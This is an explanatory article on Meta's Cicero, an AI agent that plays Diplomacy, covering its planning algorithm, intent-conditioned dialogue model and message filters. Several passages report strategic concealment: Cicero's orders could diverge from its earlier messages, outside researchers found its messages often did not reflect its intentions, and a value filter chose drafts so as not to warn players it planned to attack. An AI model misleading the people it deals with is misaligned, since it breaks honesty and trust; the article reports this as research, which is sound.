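# Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI: how it was built and what its 2022 result showed

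## The game of Diplomacy and the system in outline

Cicero is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that Meta, Facebook's owner, built to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private and then move their pieces at the same time, so a player's progress depends largely on what the others agree to do and whether they keep their word. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published online in *Science* on 22 November 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported that Cicero had played 40 games in an anonymous online league and averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents. They called it the first agent to reach human-level performance in the game. Earlier landmark programs had won at chess, Go and poker, where players gain nothing by talking to each other. Cicero had to write to people in ordinary English, with messages that fit both the position on the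 board and its own plans.

### Rules and scoring

The board is a map of Europe at the start of the twentieth century, divided into 75 land and sea regions. Each player takes one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Thirty-four regions are supply centres, and each centre a player holds can maintain one unit, an army or a fleet. Players who capture centres may build more units, and players who lose them must disband some. A player who holds 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.

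Play starts in the game-year 1901. Each spring and autumn, the players talk privately in pairs about anything they like, such as this turn's orders, a long alliance or whether to trust a neighbour. Their agreements are not binding. Each player then secretly writes one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect together. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. A player's action is the full set of orders they give in a turn.

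Support makes the talks between players matter. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* give every unit a strength of one, and each supporting unit adds one. Suppose a German army holds Burgundy and a French army attacks it from Paris. The strengths are equal, so the attack "bounces" and neither army moves. If an army in Marseille supports the attack, the strengths are two against one, and the German army has to leave Burgundy. But if a German unit in Munich supports the defence, the strengths are two against two and the attack bounces again.

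If the army in Marseille is Italian rather than French, the French player needs Italy's help to take Burgundy and cannot check a promise of help until the orders are revealed. If the Italian player promises support but orders something else, this wastes the French move and may expose Paris as well.

Few games end in an outright win, so the league needed a way to score unfinished ones. It used the sum-of-squares score, in which each player's number of centres is squared and divided by the sum of all seven squares:

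score of player *i* = *c*ᵢ² / (*c*₁² + *c*₂² + … + *c*₇²)

If a game ends with the players on 10, 8, 7, 5, 4, 0 and 0 centres, the squares are 100, 64, 49, 25, 16, 0 and 0, which add up to 254. The leader scores 100/254, or 39%, and the second player 64/254, or 25%, although their shares of the 34 centres are only 29% and 24%. Squaring rewards a lead, and it also makes a centre worth more when it is taken from a stronger opponent. The leader's score would rise to 47% with one more centre from the second player, compared with 45% if that centre came from the player on four. An outright winner gets 100% and the other players get nothing. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average is one seventh, or 14.3%.

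Cicero's league played blitz, a fast format with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Games stopped at the end of 1908, after eight game-years and at most 16 rounds of negotiation, and took less than two hours.

### Earlier Diplomacy agents

Researchers had written programs for Diplomacy since the 1980s. In the supplement to their *Science* paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe these early agents as hand-crafted reasoning procedures that usually negotiated through fixed protocols. DAIDE, a framework from the hobby, defined a symbolic language with several levels. An agent at level 20 could propose peace, an alliance or particular orders, but only by assembling permitted symbols, and it could not read sentences typed by a person.

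Neural networks were first applied to Diplomacy in 2019. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, an imitation model, meaning one trained to predict what human players did. It was trained on more than 150,000 human games. DipNet played no-press Diplomacy, in which players only submit moves. In full-press Diplomacy, players can also negotiate freely in private. Given the preceding orders, DipNet predicted the next unit's order correctly 61% of the time, and it reproduced a player's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time. It consistently beat the rule-based agents. Two thirds of its training games were full-press, but the dataset left out their messages.

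Paquette and colleagues then improved DipNet through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent plays against copies of itself and training makes the actions that led to good results more likely. Self-play had produced the strongest programs in chess and Go, where a strategy that copies of the program cannot beat is also safe against people. This is not guaranteed in Diplomacy, where an agent trained only against itself can develop habits that human allies neither expect nor understand. Meta's researchers had already seen this in no-press games, where an agent that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly among several humans. They therefore needed records of human games, including the players' messages for the full game.

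### The team and its data

Cicero's 26 authors worked at or with Meta's Fundamental AI Research group. Most specialized in language models, planning or game theory, and three contributed expertise in Diplomacy. One of the three, Andrew Goff, is a three-time world champion, according to Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero*.

Meta licensed data on 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, a site where people play Diplomacy online. Of these games, 40,408 contained dialogue, with a total of 12,901,662 messages, or about 320 per game. Before handing the data over, webDiplomacy removed account identities and automatically redacted personal information. The researchers compared the automatic redaction with 100 games that people had redacted by hand and found that it had missed nothing.

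The training data came from ordinary games, so it included weak players and bad habits. To steer Cicero towards better play, the team labelled each training example with the player's rating, in five bands, and set the label to the top band when Cicero played. Cicero still picked up other habits from the data. Brown and colleagues counted pronouns in the messages and found that 75% were masculine and 1% feminine, and Cicero also tended to call other players "he".

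### One turn, step by step

Cicero combines several models. A planning component chooses the moves, and a language model, a network trained to produce text, writes messages based on that plan. For example, suppose Cicero plays Italy and has a unit in Greece, next to Bulgaria, while Austria has an army in Serbia that could support an attack there. The planning component might choose to attack Bulgaria with Austria's support, and the language model would then write a message asking Austria for it.

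Cicero uses the position, the recent orders and its own conversations with the other six players to predict a policy for each of them, meaning a probability for each action the player might take. It cannot see the messages the others send one another. Austria might support the move into Bulgaria with a probability of 30% and keep its army at home with a probability of 50%. An imitation model produces the initial probabilities and takes the conversation into account, so a friendly message from Austria can raise the probability of support. A planning algorithm called piKL then adjusts the prediction towards actions that would benefit Austria.

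Cicero then chooses its own action. Paquette and colleagues put the average number of possible orders for a unit at 26, which gives a player with ten units roughly 10¹⁴ combinations, so the planner compares only a few dozen plausible candidates. It rates each candidate by the position it would probably lead to, given what the other players are likely to do. The rating comes from a value function, a network that estimates every player's final score from a board position. Human games alone were a poor basis for training this network, because they provided only about 100,000 final results, and the result of a whole game is a very noisy guide to how good a position is halfway through. The team therefore trained the value function through self-play, with a penalty that kept the simulated players close to human habits.

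Cicero pairs its chosen action with an action for the recipient, Austria, that Austria might plausibly take and that would help Cicero. This pair is the intent, the plan that steers the language model. If the intent is for Italy to enter Bulgaria with Austria's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" The model drafts candidate messages in this way, and a series of filters rejects those that look nonsensical, contradict the intent or would harm Cicero's position. Cicero then sends Austria a message that passes.

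Cicero recomputes its plan each time it sends or receives a message, so a refusal from Austria may lead it to give up on Bulgaria and write to Turkey instead. At the deadline, it submits its most recent plan as its orders. Those orders can differ from what it told another player minutes earlier, even if the message matched its plan at the time.

Seven kinds of trained model ran during a game, going by the inventory in Brown and colleagues.

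| Model | Sees the conversation? | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model | Yes | The text of a message, given an intent |
| Imitation model of actions | Yes | First estimate of what each player would do |
| Imitation model of intents | Yes | Actions that a human would be likely to bring up next |
| Message scheduler | Yes | Whether to write to a given player at all |
| Filter classifiers (16) | Most of them | Whether a draft was nonsense |
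| Self-play policy | No | Likely combinations of actions across players |
| Value function | No | Each player's expected final score |

The last two rows show a limit of the design. Simulating conversations during self-play would have required too much computation, so the networks Cicero used to evaluate positions did not take messages as input. They learned the effects of negotiation only indirectly, from patterns in human moves, such as two neighbours repeatedly attacking the same third player.

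### Hardware

Blitz games had five-minute turns, which left little time for all this. Writing one message took 10 to 30 seconds. For these games, Brown and colleagues used machines that each had 80 processor cores and eight Nvidia V100 GPUs, data-centre graphics chips commonly used to run neural networks at the time. They used a separate machine for the conversation with each opponent, and one more to keep the orders up to date. With all six opponents still in the game, Cicero therefore used seven machines, or 56 GPUs if the machines were all of the same type.

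Normally, any new message made Cicero restart its current draft. In blitz games, people wrote faster than Cicero could finish a draft, so it might never have sent anything. The team therefore let only messages from a draft's recipient interrupt it. A message from Russia no longer stopped Cicero from finishing a draft to Austria, so the draft could be slightly out of date when Cicero sent it.

Training Cicero took far more hardware than playing the game. The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters, small even by 2022 standards, and was trained on the Diplomacy messages using 256 V100 GPUs.

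### What Meta released

Meta announced at launch, in *CICERO* (2022), that it was open-sourcing the code and models. The code is in a public GitHub repository, facebookresearch/diplomacy_cicero, under the permissive MIT licence, except for a folder of tools for displaying games and connecting to webDiplomacy, which is under a version of the stricter AGPL. The model weights, or trained parameters, came as an encrypted download, and at launch users had to request the password by email. A later copy of the repository, ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, includes the password and lists the weights under CC BY-NC 4.0, which rules out commercial use. Meta's own repository no longer appears to be in development. A SourceForge listing, *Diplomacy Cicero* (2025), describes it as archived and read-only, though still public.

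The repository also contains records of the games Cicero played, with the conversations of players who consented. The numbers behind the paper's figures and tables are in a 52.7 MB file that Bakhtin and colleagues deposited on Zenodo, an open archive for research data.

Meta did not release the human messages. According to the supplement, only the paper's authors may access them, for privacy reasons, because language models can leak text from their training data. Meta AI's launch post invited researchers to submit proposals for access to "the data", whereas the code was released publicly. Outsiders can therefore run Cicero, change its planning and repeat the self-play training on top of the released models, but they cannot retrain the dialogue model or the imitation models on the original games, or inspect that data.

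## How Cicero predicted other players and chose its moves

Before choosing its own orders, Cicero had to predict those of the other six players, using their messages without treating them all as truthful. Self-play and imitation are the two standard ways to train a model for this, but neither was enough in Diplomacy, so Cicero's planning algorithm, piKL, used both.

### Why self-play and imitation fall short

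Self-play does not offer the same safety in seven-player Diplomacy as it does in chess and Go, because Diplomacy can have several equilibria. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, but a strategy from one equilibrium may do badly among people who follow another. For example, an agent that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up using English.

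The same problem arises with moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, without human games. Six copies of DORA easily beat a single agent built from human data, but a single DORA did poorly among six agents of that kind. The result depended on which conventions most of the players followed, so neither type was simply stronger.

DORA also did poorly against people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, ran a 200-game no-press tournament with one AI agent and six people in each game. DORA's average score was 13%, slightly less than an equal share, and it came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Diplodocus-High, an agent trained with a version of piKL, averaged 27% and came first. The standard errors of three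 and four points were too large to show that Diplodocus-High was better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA was clear.

Starting self-play from an imitation model does not keep the resulting play close to that of humans. The 2022 team also tested DNVI, which started from an imitation model and then trained freely against itself, and its moves drifted away from human play as training went on. DORA's moves were even further from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that DORA correctly predicted only 29.1% of the orders people gave their units.

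An imitation model follows human conventions, but it also copies human mistakes, and other players can manipulate it. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, the model first predicts, with a probability of about 94%, that England will send an army by sea to Norway, a natural continuation of England's opening. Russia would much prefer that army to go to Belgium, and writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England never agreed to this, but the model now gives a probability of 85% to Belgium.

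The researchers explain that people usually send such a message after a real agreement. The model learned that the message and the move go together, but not that the agreement causes both. A player can therefore change the prediction at will by sending the message without an agreement. This would be dangerous for an agent that based its own moves on the model.

### The piKL algorithm

Jacob and colleagues designed piKL to keep the human conventions in an imitation model while correcting its mistakes. The algorithm assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to act as the imitation model predicts. The imitation model's prediction is the anchor policy, and piKL looks for the policy that maximises

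expected score − λ × KL(policy ‖ anchor policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each action, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the anchor probability, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero if the two policies are identical and large if the new policy often chooses actions that are very unlikely under the anchor policy. The anchor strength, λ, sets how much this distance counts against a policy. A large λ keeps the prediction close to human habit, while a smaller one lets it favor actions with higher expected scores.

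The solution has a simple form. If *Q* is the average score an action would bring, given what the other players have been doing in the calculation so far, then

weight of an action = anchor probability × exp(*Q* / λ)

Dividing each weight by their sum turns the weights into probabilities. If one action is worth λ more than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by *e*, or about 2.7.

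Suppose Austria can either support Italy or attack it. The anchor policy gives support a probability of 0.8 and attack 0.2, but attacking has a higher expected score, 0.20 compared with 0.15. At λ = 0.1, support has a weight of 0.8 × exp(1.5) = 3.59 and attack has a weight of 0.2 × exp(2) = 1.48, so the chance of an attack is 1.48 / 5.07, or about 29%. That chance falls to 23% at λ = 0.3, close to the anchor's 20%, and rises to 97% at λ = 0.01.

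This example keeps the two values fixed, but in a real calculation they depend on the other players. If Austria becomes more likely to attack, Italy has more reason to defend, and a defended Italy is a less rewarding target. piKL therefore repeats the update many times for all the players it is modelling, and it averages the results:

policy after round *t* = (*t* − 1)/*t* × policy after round *t* − 1 + 1/*t* × new policy

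After four rounds, for example, each round's policy counts for a quarter of the average. Averaging stops the prediction from swinging back and forth as the players respond to each other.

Jacob and colleagues proved that the averaged policy stays within a distance of the anchor that is inversely proportional to λ. They also proved that this policy is close to an equilibrium of the original game, but only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For seven-player Diplomacy, the evidence for piKL is experimental. In no-press games, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored slightly more than planning without an anchor and predicted human moves better. A weak pull towards human habits therefore made the agent stronger, at least against the human-like agents in this test.

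piKL also offers some protection against false messages. Russia's "thanks" still changes the anchor policy, but the convoy to Belgium loses weight if it would be bad for England. Bakhtin and colleagues write that planning removes the weakness in the imitation model. The protection depends on the cost of the move, however, because Cicero had no component for judging whether a message was true. If a lie points to a move that would suit its supposed author, piKL has little reason to reject it.

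### Why Cicero used several anchor strengths

Cicero used DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which draws a λ for each player at random in every round. Using a single λ would give everyone the same mix of habit and calculation. The six possible values, each representing a type of player, rise from 0.001 to 0.3 by a constant factor of about three. A player with a high λ does what the conversation and human habit suggest, while one with a low λ abandons both for a small gain.

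In the Austrian example, the six values give chances of attack from 23% to almost 100%, with an average of about 68%. Cicero would then look for a move that does reasonably well whether or not Austria attacks.

The tournament team had tested a simpler approach with BRBot, an agent trained to exploit opponents on the assumption that they play exactly as the imitation model predicts. In games among a mixed group of AI agents, BRBot averaged 18%, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. The researchers think people make fewer serious blunders than an imitation model does, so an agent that relies on those blunders does worse than expected. BRBot also scored lower in the human tournament, with 23% against 26% and 27%, but that gap was too small to be conclusive.

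An agent anchored to human play can still find moves that people don't already favour. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid.

Cicero also adjusted λ to the position. The team had noticed informally that people seem to care less about a given difference in value when the outcome is very uncertain, so they multiplied λ by a factor that grew with the spread of likely scores. This roughly doubled λ when the spread was twice what is typical at the start of a game. On the first turn, they multiplied λ by a further factor of ten, so that Cicero predicted and played about the same variety of openings as people do.

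### Planning a turn

Cicero began each plan with a shortlist of actions for every player. It drew 30 from the imitation model, which took its conversations into account. That model was slow and could miss strong but unusual moves, so Cicero also drew up to 1,024 actions from its self-play policy, a faster network that did not take messages as input, and kept the 30 most probable under that policy. From these 60, it selected the 35 with the highest probability under the imitation model. Their relative probabilities under that model served as the anchor policy.

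Cicero then had to predict what each opponent would do. Running piKL for all seven players at once had worked in no-press Diplomacy, but it gives misleading predictions when players talk in private. If Cicero is Italy and has told Austria that it will move to Venice, a joint calculation would let France respond to a plan it has never heard about. Cicero therefore ran a separate calculation with each opponent, based only on the board, recent moves and the messages the two had exchanged.

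Each of these pairwise calculations had 256 rounds. In each round, Cicero drew an anchor strength and an action for itself and for the opponent. The self-play policy supplied plausible orders for the other five players, given those two actions. Cicero then simulated the turn and used the value function to estimate the two players' final scores from the resulting position. It used these estimates to update *Q* for the next round.

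This produced six separate predictions, which left out any coordination among the opponents. Suppose Germany has privately agreed to support a French move into either Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero does not know which. If it predicts the two players separately, it will often imagine France moving to one region while Germany supports a move to the other. To correct this, Cicero sampled 1,000 combinations of actions from the six predictions and gave each one a weight:

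weight = probability of the combination under the self-play policy / product of each player's separate probabilities under that policy

As an invented example, suppose two countries each choose Ruhr or Munich with a probability of 50%. If their choices are independent, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. If the self-play policy instead gives 45% to each matching combination and 5% to each mismatch, the weights are 1.8 (45/25) and 0.2 (5/25). Applying them raises the share of matching plans from 50% to 90%. Ruhr and Munich are still equally likely targets, but Cicero can prepare for a supported attack on one of them.

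Finally, Cicero chose its own action by calculating each candidate's expected score against the weighted combinations and adding λ times the logarithm of the action's anchor probability, with λ fixed at 0.003. This slightly favored moves consistent with its conversations. An action ten times as likely as another under the anchor policy gained an advantage of 0.003 × ln(10), or about 0.007, so an alternative with an expected final score 0.7 percentage points higher was enough to outweigh it. Cicero expected the other players to stick more closely to their habits and conversations than it did.

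Bakhtin and colleagues use one game to illustrate the effect of dialogue. Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England that both would benefit from ending. It has just proposed a truce that would let England concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers tried three replies from the same position.

| England's reply | What Cicero planned |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | Predicted with 85% probability that England would withdraw, pulled its fleet back as agreed and began moving armies away from the coast |
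| Refuses, saying it cannot trust France | Predicted with about 90% probability that England would attack, sent its fleet against Edinburgh and kept its armies on the coast |
| Agrees, but only if France also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland | Pulled its fleet back, but kept its armies on the coast to defend |

The first two replies changed the anchor policy, and Cicero's plan changed with it. In the third case, the conversation favored leaving Kiel and Holland, but the value function rated the resulting position as too exposed.

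### Training the value function

All these calculations depended on the value function, because piKL can reject a bad proposal only if that function gives a low estimate for the position that would follow. The estimates also had to be accurate for games in which people negotiate, even though self-play included no conversation.

To capture the effects of negotiation, the team trained an imitation model to predict the orders of all seven players together, so that it learned which actions tend to occur in combination. They then used this joint prediction as the anchor for self-play. The method, Correlated and Shared piKL, or CoShar piKL, gives a weight to a whole combination of actions:

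weight of a combination = joint anchor probability × exp(sum of the players' *Q* values / λ)

Seven players with 35 actions each have more than 60 billion possible combinations of actions, far too many to calculate on every turn. The team therefore used an approximation that moved towards the CoShar solution one small step at a time, with λ = 0.03 and 100 sampled combinations. On each turn of a self-play game, the program calculated an improved joint policy, estimated the value of the position under that policy and sampled a combination of actions to continue the game. The team trained the policy and value networks on these results but kept the human anchor fixed.

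Bakhtin and colleagues compared this value function with three alternatives by testing each in an otherwise identical agent. Each version of the agent faced two sets of opponents: six imitation agents that coordinated their moves, and a mixed population of agents that planned independently.

| How the value function was trained | Average score against six coordinating agents | Average score among independent agents |
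|---|---|---|
| Imitation, players treated separately | 45% | 17% |
| Imitation, players treated jointly | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play, ignoring coordination (the Diplodocus method) | 47% | 26% |
| Self-play, modelling coordination (Cicero) | 55% | 22% |

Cicero's method was eight points better than the Diplodocus method when the opponents coordinated and four points worse when they did not, with standard errors of about one point. This reversal is good evidence that the value function had learned something specific about coordination, since a network that was better at judging positions in general should have done better in both tests. The opponents were programs, so the size of the gain against people is unknown.

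Cicero's planning could not account for how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that planning treated dialogue only as information about players' actions in the current turn. If Cicero broke a promise to Austria, the value function could take account of the resulting position and the recent orders, but not the promise. Austria's angry reply could change Cicero's predictions on the next turn, but Cicero could not take that reaction into account when deciding whether to break the promise. It also could not plan for a friendly message that might help it three game years later.

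### A later comparison with a language model

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a general language model could learn to choose moves as well as Cicero's specialised networks. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to give orders to one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it had already chosen, so it didn't have to compare every possible combination of orders. The training data came from games played by DipNet, the early imitation agent, with piKL used to calculate the value of each action. DipLLM was therefore trained to reproduce piKL's results without running piKL on every turn.

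In no-press games among five agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. To save time, Xu and colleagues ran every agent in this comparison without search, so Cicero played the moves its policy network proposed, without its usual planning. In a separate test, they put one DipLLM, still without search, against six copies of Cicero that did search. DipLLM's win rate stayed above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, even as they increased Cicero's search.

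These results show that a fine-tuned language model can match or beat Cicero's move selection when nobody talks. Xu and colleagues put DipLLM's training data at 1.5% of Cicero's, but they estimated Cicero's total from its use of GPUs. They also left out Diplodocus, the agent Meta built for no-press play. Diplodocus would have been a harder opponent, because Cicero's networks had trained to expect private coordination, which was a disadvantage among independent agents in Meta's own tests.

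## How Cicero turned its plans into messages

Good moves are enough in no-press games, but in the full game Cicero also had to persuade other players to help it. It sent an average of 128 messages per game, and Brown and colleagues wanted few or no mistakes in them, because Cicero could lose an ally over a single nonsensical message. A language model trained only to imitate human messages would write fluently about Diplomacy, but nothing would tie its messages to the moves the planner had chosen. The team used intents to link the messages to those moves, then filtered out drafts that still contained mistakes.

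### The language model

The team started with R2C2, an existing encoder-decoder language model. The encoder converts the input text into numbers, and the decoder uses these to write the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. R2C2 had learned by restoring passages of internet text that had pieces missing or scrambled. The team then trained it on the webDiplomacy messages.

For each message, the model's input contained the sender's conversations with all six other players, the position, recent orders, any votes for a draw, the game's settings and the time since the last message. It also contained the sender's rating band and the intent. Training raised the probability of the message that the person had actually written:

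probability of a message = product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input, the intent and the tokens before it

The top rating band, which Cicero always used, covered roughly the best 20% of players. The input could hold 2,048 tokens, twice R2C2's original limit, and the program cut off anything beyond that. When writing, the model picked each token at random from the most probable ones, which together made up 90% of the probability, so it could produce different drafts from the same input.

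Cicero was weak at writing the first message of a game because it had no earlier conversation to set the style. Diplomacy experts wrote sample openings, and the program inserted two of them into the model's input as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, participants preferred the one written with these samples 73% of the time.

### What an intent is

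Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the actions its sender and recipient would most likely take if neither wrote anything more after it arrived. The intent runs from the current turn through the next turn in which units move. When Italy asks Austria for support into Bulgaria, for instance, the intent contains all of both countries' orders, including Italy's move from Greece and Austria's support from Serbia.

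An intent includes actions for both the sender and the other player, and the message need not mention all of the sender's actions, so an intent is not a promise. It can also differ from the orders a player finally submits, because later messages may change the plan. Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion on the team, wrote in a Reddit question session under the team's account, MetaAI_Official, that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them but sometimes changed its plan afterwards.

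The team considered richer intents that would also set a message's tone, focus it on particular orders or cover a third player's moves. These would have been harder to infer from human messages and harder for the planner to choose, and they could have produced inputs unlike anything in the training data. The simpler intents left Cicero with little control over when to ask a question, explain a move or reveal information.

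### Labelling human messages

Human players had not recorded their intents, so the team had to infer one for every message in the data. The orders submitted at the end of the turn were unreliable evidence of what a player meant when writing a message. For example, England might ask whether its fleet in the North Sea should support the French army in Belgium, and France might reply that the army is moving to Holland. England may then support that move, even though its question was about holding Belgium. Orders can also contradict a message because the player lied, such as by promising support and then attacking.

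The team therefore trained a separate network to predict both players' orders from the conversation up to the message in question. Three changes brought its predictions closer to the content of the messages:

- **A better starting point.** The network began as a model already trained to write Diplomacy messages, so it was familiar with how players talk.
- **Artificial agreement.** The program added a message from each player at the end of the conversation: "I've entered those orders." The network then predicted what the two would do if they had just agreed.
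- **Fewer lies.** The team removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive from this network's training data. To find them, a dialogue model estimated how likely a player was to open the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn", given the conversation and the moves that followed it.

Meta's team tested the network on 194 messages they had labelled by hand with the orders each one mentioned. The network's predictions contained those orders 77% of the time at first, then 87%, 93% and 97% as the team added the three changes. The test did not cover any other orders in the intent.

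The dialogue model still trained on the deceptive messages. If a player wrote "I'll support you" and then attacked, the label would ideally be the support that the message proposed. The model could therefore learn from both honest and dishonest players to write messages that matched the intent. If Cicero supplied its real plan as the intent, the message should be truthful.

### Choosing an intent during a game

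During a game, the planner supplied the intents. It limited Cicero's half for the current turn to the one action Cicero intended to play, so that Cicero would not discuss one move while planning another.

For the recipient's half, Cicero first listed plausible actions. To make the list, an action had to be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely action, both in the planner's prediction and in the predictions of a model trained on the labelled human intents. Cicero then chose the listed action with the highest expected score for itself.

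In the earlier example, Austria has a 50% chance of keeping its army at home and a 30% chance of supporting Italy's attack on Bulgaria. The cut-off is then 5%, so both actions pass the planner's test. If Austria has a 1% chance of abandoning Serbia, that action fails, however much Italy would like it. Cicero would ask for support into Bulgaria if people also tended to discuss such a move in similar conversations. When no action passed both tests, Cicero used the most likely one according to the human-intent model.

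To save time, Cicero used the human-intent model instead of planning to fill in the later turns of an intent, based on the actions already chosen for the current turn. It then wrote all these orders out as text and added them to the dialogue model's input.

### The effect on the messages

Bakhtin and colleagues show how the messages change with the intent, using three intents for England in the same position. In the first, England moves an army by sea to Belgium with French and German support, and the model writes to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" In the second, England sends the army to Norway and a fleet into the Barents Sea against Russia. The model writes to Germany about both moves, but to Russia only about whether it would mind an English army in Norway. In the third, England takes Norway and helps France into Belgium, so the model writes to France with an offer of support there.

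The team also compared Cicero's dialogue model with two versions that had less information. Two Diplomacy experts rated unfiltered messages from each version in 126 situations.

| What the model received | Consistent with the position | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and game information | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
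| Conversation, game information and intent (Cicero) | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human messages. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

Most of the improvement in describing the position came from giving the model information about the game. Intents did more for consistency with the plan. The number of messages that failed this test fell from 30 with conversation alone to 21 with game information, then to 9 with intents. Messages rated "high quality" had to be notably better than an average human's, so 37% is a better result than it may sound.

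Both raters had co-written the paper. They knew that a model had written every message, but not which version. They had also picked the situations for being interesting, so the percentages are better evidence of the differences between versions than of Cicero's usual quality. The team did not test the version without intents against people because, as MetaAI_Official explained, the researchers expected it to frustrate players and be recognized as an AI. Outside researchers later studied 24 games and found that Cicero's messages often did not reflect its intentions in the game, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024).

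### Filtering out nonsense

Even when given intents, the dialogue model mentioned moves that had never happened, miscounted units and contradicted itself. One mistake could lead to more, because the model imitated its own earlier messages. The first filter was a set of 16 classifiers, networks trained to distinguish real human messages from faulty ones.

The team produced the faulty messages in several ways. One program swapped the names of places or countries, so "Move to Paris this turn" could become "Move to Picardy this turn". Another removed up to three earlier messages from the conversation, which made a sensible reply look like a non sequitur. The team also blanked out half the words in real messages and filled the gaps using a model without access to the board, which produced plausible but often wrong messages. Some classifiers specialised in numbers, negations or explanations, which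 the dialogue model handled badly.

The filter rejected a draft if any of the 16 classifiers gave it a probability of nonsense above that classifier's own threshold. Experts labelled 96 of the 362 messages in an evaluation set as nonsense, and the filter caught 83% of those. In live games it rejected 53% of all drafts. If nonsense was about as common in those drafts as in the evaluation set (27%), roughly half or more of the rejected drafts were sensible.

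A strict filter can also favour bland messages, since "ok" is unlikely to contain a mistake. The team checked for this and found only a small shift towards short replies. Filtering reduced the median message length by 7.3%, and by 1.7% among messages with at least 30 characters.

### Checking a draft against the plan

The second filter looked for drafts that contradicted Cicero's half of the intent. A model that predicted actions from dialogue estimated the probability of Cicero's planned action twice, once from the existing conversation and once with the draft added. Cicero rejected drafts that made the action noticeably less likely. For example, if Cicero is playing Italy and plans to move its fleet from Greece to Bulgaria, a draft telling Austria that the fleet will stay in Greece should fail.

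Brown and colleagues calibrated this filter on 1,013 messages from five games, but only 20 of these messages contradicted their intent. At the chosen threshold, the filter caught 13 of the 20 contradictions (65%) and rejected about 240 of the other messages (24%), or around 18 consistent messages for every contradiction caught. The 65% is a rough estimate because it is based on so few contradictions, and the team measured it on the same messages it had used to set the threshold.

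A Diplomacy expert reviewed the filter's decisions in five self-play games and found that most of the rejected drafts were not clear contradictions but were often poor or "generic waffle", so losing them may have done little harm. In live games, the filter rejected 19% of drafts.

Some contradictions still got past the filters. In a test game against one of the authors, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move a unit from Apulia to Venice, and Italy agreed. Cicero later wrote, "I'm not a fan of the move to Venice", and Italy protested that the move had been Cicero's idea. Meta published this exchange as an example of what its filters could miss. The second filter was poorly suited to catching the message, because it tested only whether a draft fitted Cicero's own planned orders, and this message was about Italy's. Catching it therefore depended on the nonsense classifiers, most of which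 received the earlier conversation as input.

### Telling the truth without warning the target

Giving the dialogue model Cicero's real plan helped allies coordinate with it, but could also warn players that Cicero was about to attack them. In the Stanford CS25 lecture *Strategic Games*, co-author Noam Brown recalled a draft from early testing in which England told France that it had hostile intentions and then added, "Please provide a croissant." Hostile plans also tended to produce strange messages because people rarely announce their attacks, which left the model few examples to learn from.

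The team could have kept Cicero's messages from leaking its real plan by giving the dialogue model a false one. Brown explained that they always used the real plan because the value function did not take messages into account, so it could not be used to compare what a lie would gain on the board with the trust it would lose.

The third filter, based on value, was the team's answer to leaks. Cicero generated eight drafts and estimated the effect of each in three steps:

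1. It added the draft to the conversation and updated its anchor policy for the recipient.
2. It ran piKL again to predict the recipient's response.
3. It calculated the expected score of its own planned action against that response.

As an invented example, suppose Cicero's attack on France leads to an expected score of 20% if France leaves its coast open and 14% if France defends it. If a harmless message leaves a 30% chance that France defends, the attack is worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 14 = 18.2%. If a revealing message raises that chance to 80%, the attack is worth only 15.2%.

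Cicero used this filter when the best and worst drafts' scores differed by at least 0.7 percentage points or by a factor of at least 1.1, which the team expected to happen about 15% of the time. It then discarded the three lowest-scoring drafts and chose at random among the rest. The team preferred this to always sending the highest-scoring draft because it mainly wanted to prevent serious blunders. In a test on 127 situations, Diplomacy experts who had a preference chose the accepted message over the rejected one 62% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

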